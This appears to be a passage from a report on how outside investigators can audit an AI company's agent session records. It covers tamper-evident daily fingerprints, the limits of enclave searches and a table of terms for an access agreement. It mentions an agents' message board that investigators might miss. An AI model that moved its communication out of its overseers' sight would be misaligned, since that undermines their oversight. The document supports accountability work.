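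Even if it works as intended, an enclave also can't detect that the company left sessions out. The gateway could reduce this risk by computing a digital fingerprint of each day's records and sending it to the evaluator the same night. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the records' contents, but it would let the evaluator detect any later deletion or edit. The company could still fail to record a session, so the comparison with the version-control system remains useful.

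These tools suit questions that someone can write down in advance. An investigator in an enclave would have gotten an exact count of whatever they searched for, but would not have come across the agents' message board by chance.

### What an access agreement should fix

The company should settle the terms with an investigator before an incident, while neither side knows which terms will help it. These terms draw on the 2026 cases.

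| Matter | What the example company could agree to |
|---|---|
| Dates | The investigator sets them and can extend them if the records point to earlier or later events |
| Questions | The investigator writes them, and the company may add some but not strike any out |
| Choice of records | The company fixes the full list of sessions first, and the investigator then supplies the random seed and names any others it wants |
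| Completeness | The investigator traces 100 code changes back to their sessions and publishes the result |
| State of the records | The company attests in writing to what it removed or masked, and lists known gaps and alterations |
| Employees' data | The investigator reads coded copies in the reading room and requests hidden fields one at a time |
| Interviews | The investigator chooses whom to ask, employees may decline, and managers don't attend |
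| Quotations | No fixed limit, but the investigator paraphrases employees' words unless the exact wording decides the question |
| Redactions | Only for listed reasons, never because a finding is unfavourable, with a label for each |
| Redaction statement | The investigator writes it alone, and the company can't edit it |
| Drafts | The company has ten working days to respond, after which the investigator may publish with the agreed redactions |
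| Money | No payment that depends on the findings and no other significant business between the two |

The limits on quotation protect Ruth without hiding the evidence. The investigator could report that a user asked for one job to skip a check, and would need to quote Ruth's exact words only if readers disputed what she had allowed.

The company can fairly ask investigators to protect its secrets in return. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which company made it, and they refer to it by a code name. Even careful investigators can be targeted, though. METR's *Updates* describe two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for public models and probed METR's systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.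 If the transcripts stay in the company's own reading room, a break-in at the investigator's office can't expose them.

The agreement also needs a rule for refusals, since the company will sometimes have a good reason to withhold a record. The investigator should be able to publish the number of refusals and the company's reasons. A cleared third person whom both sides accept could read the withheld records and report only whether any contain an incident.
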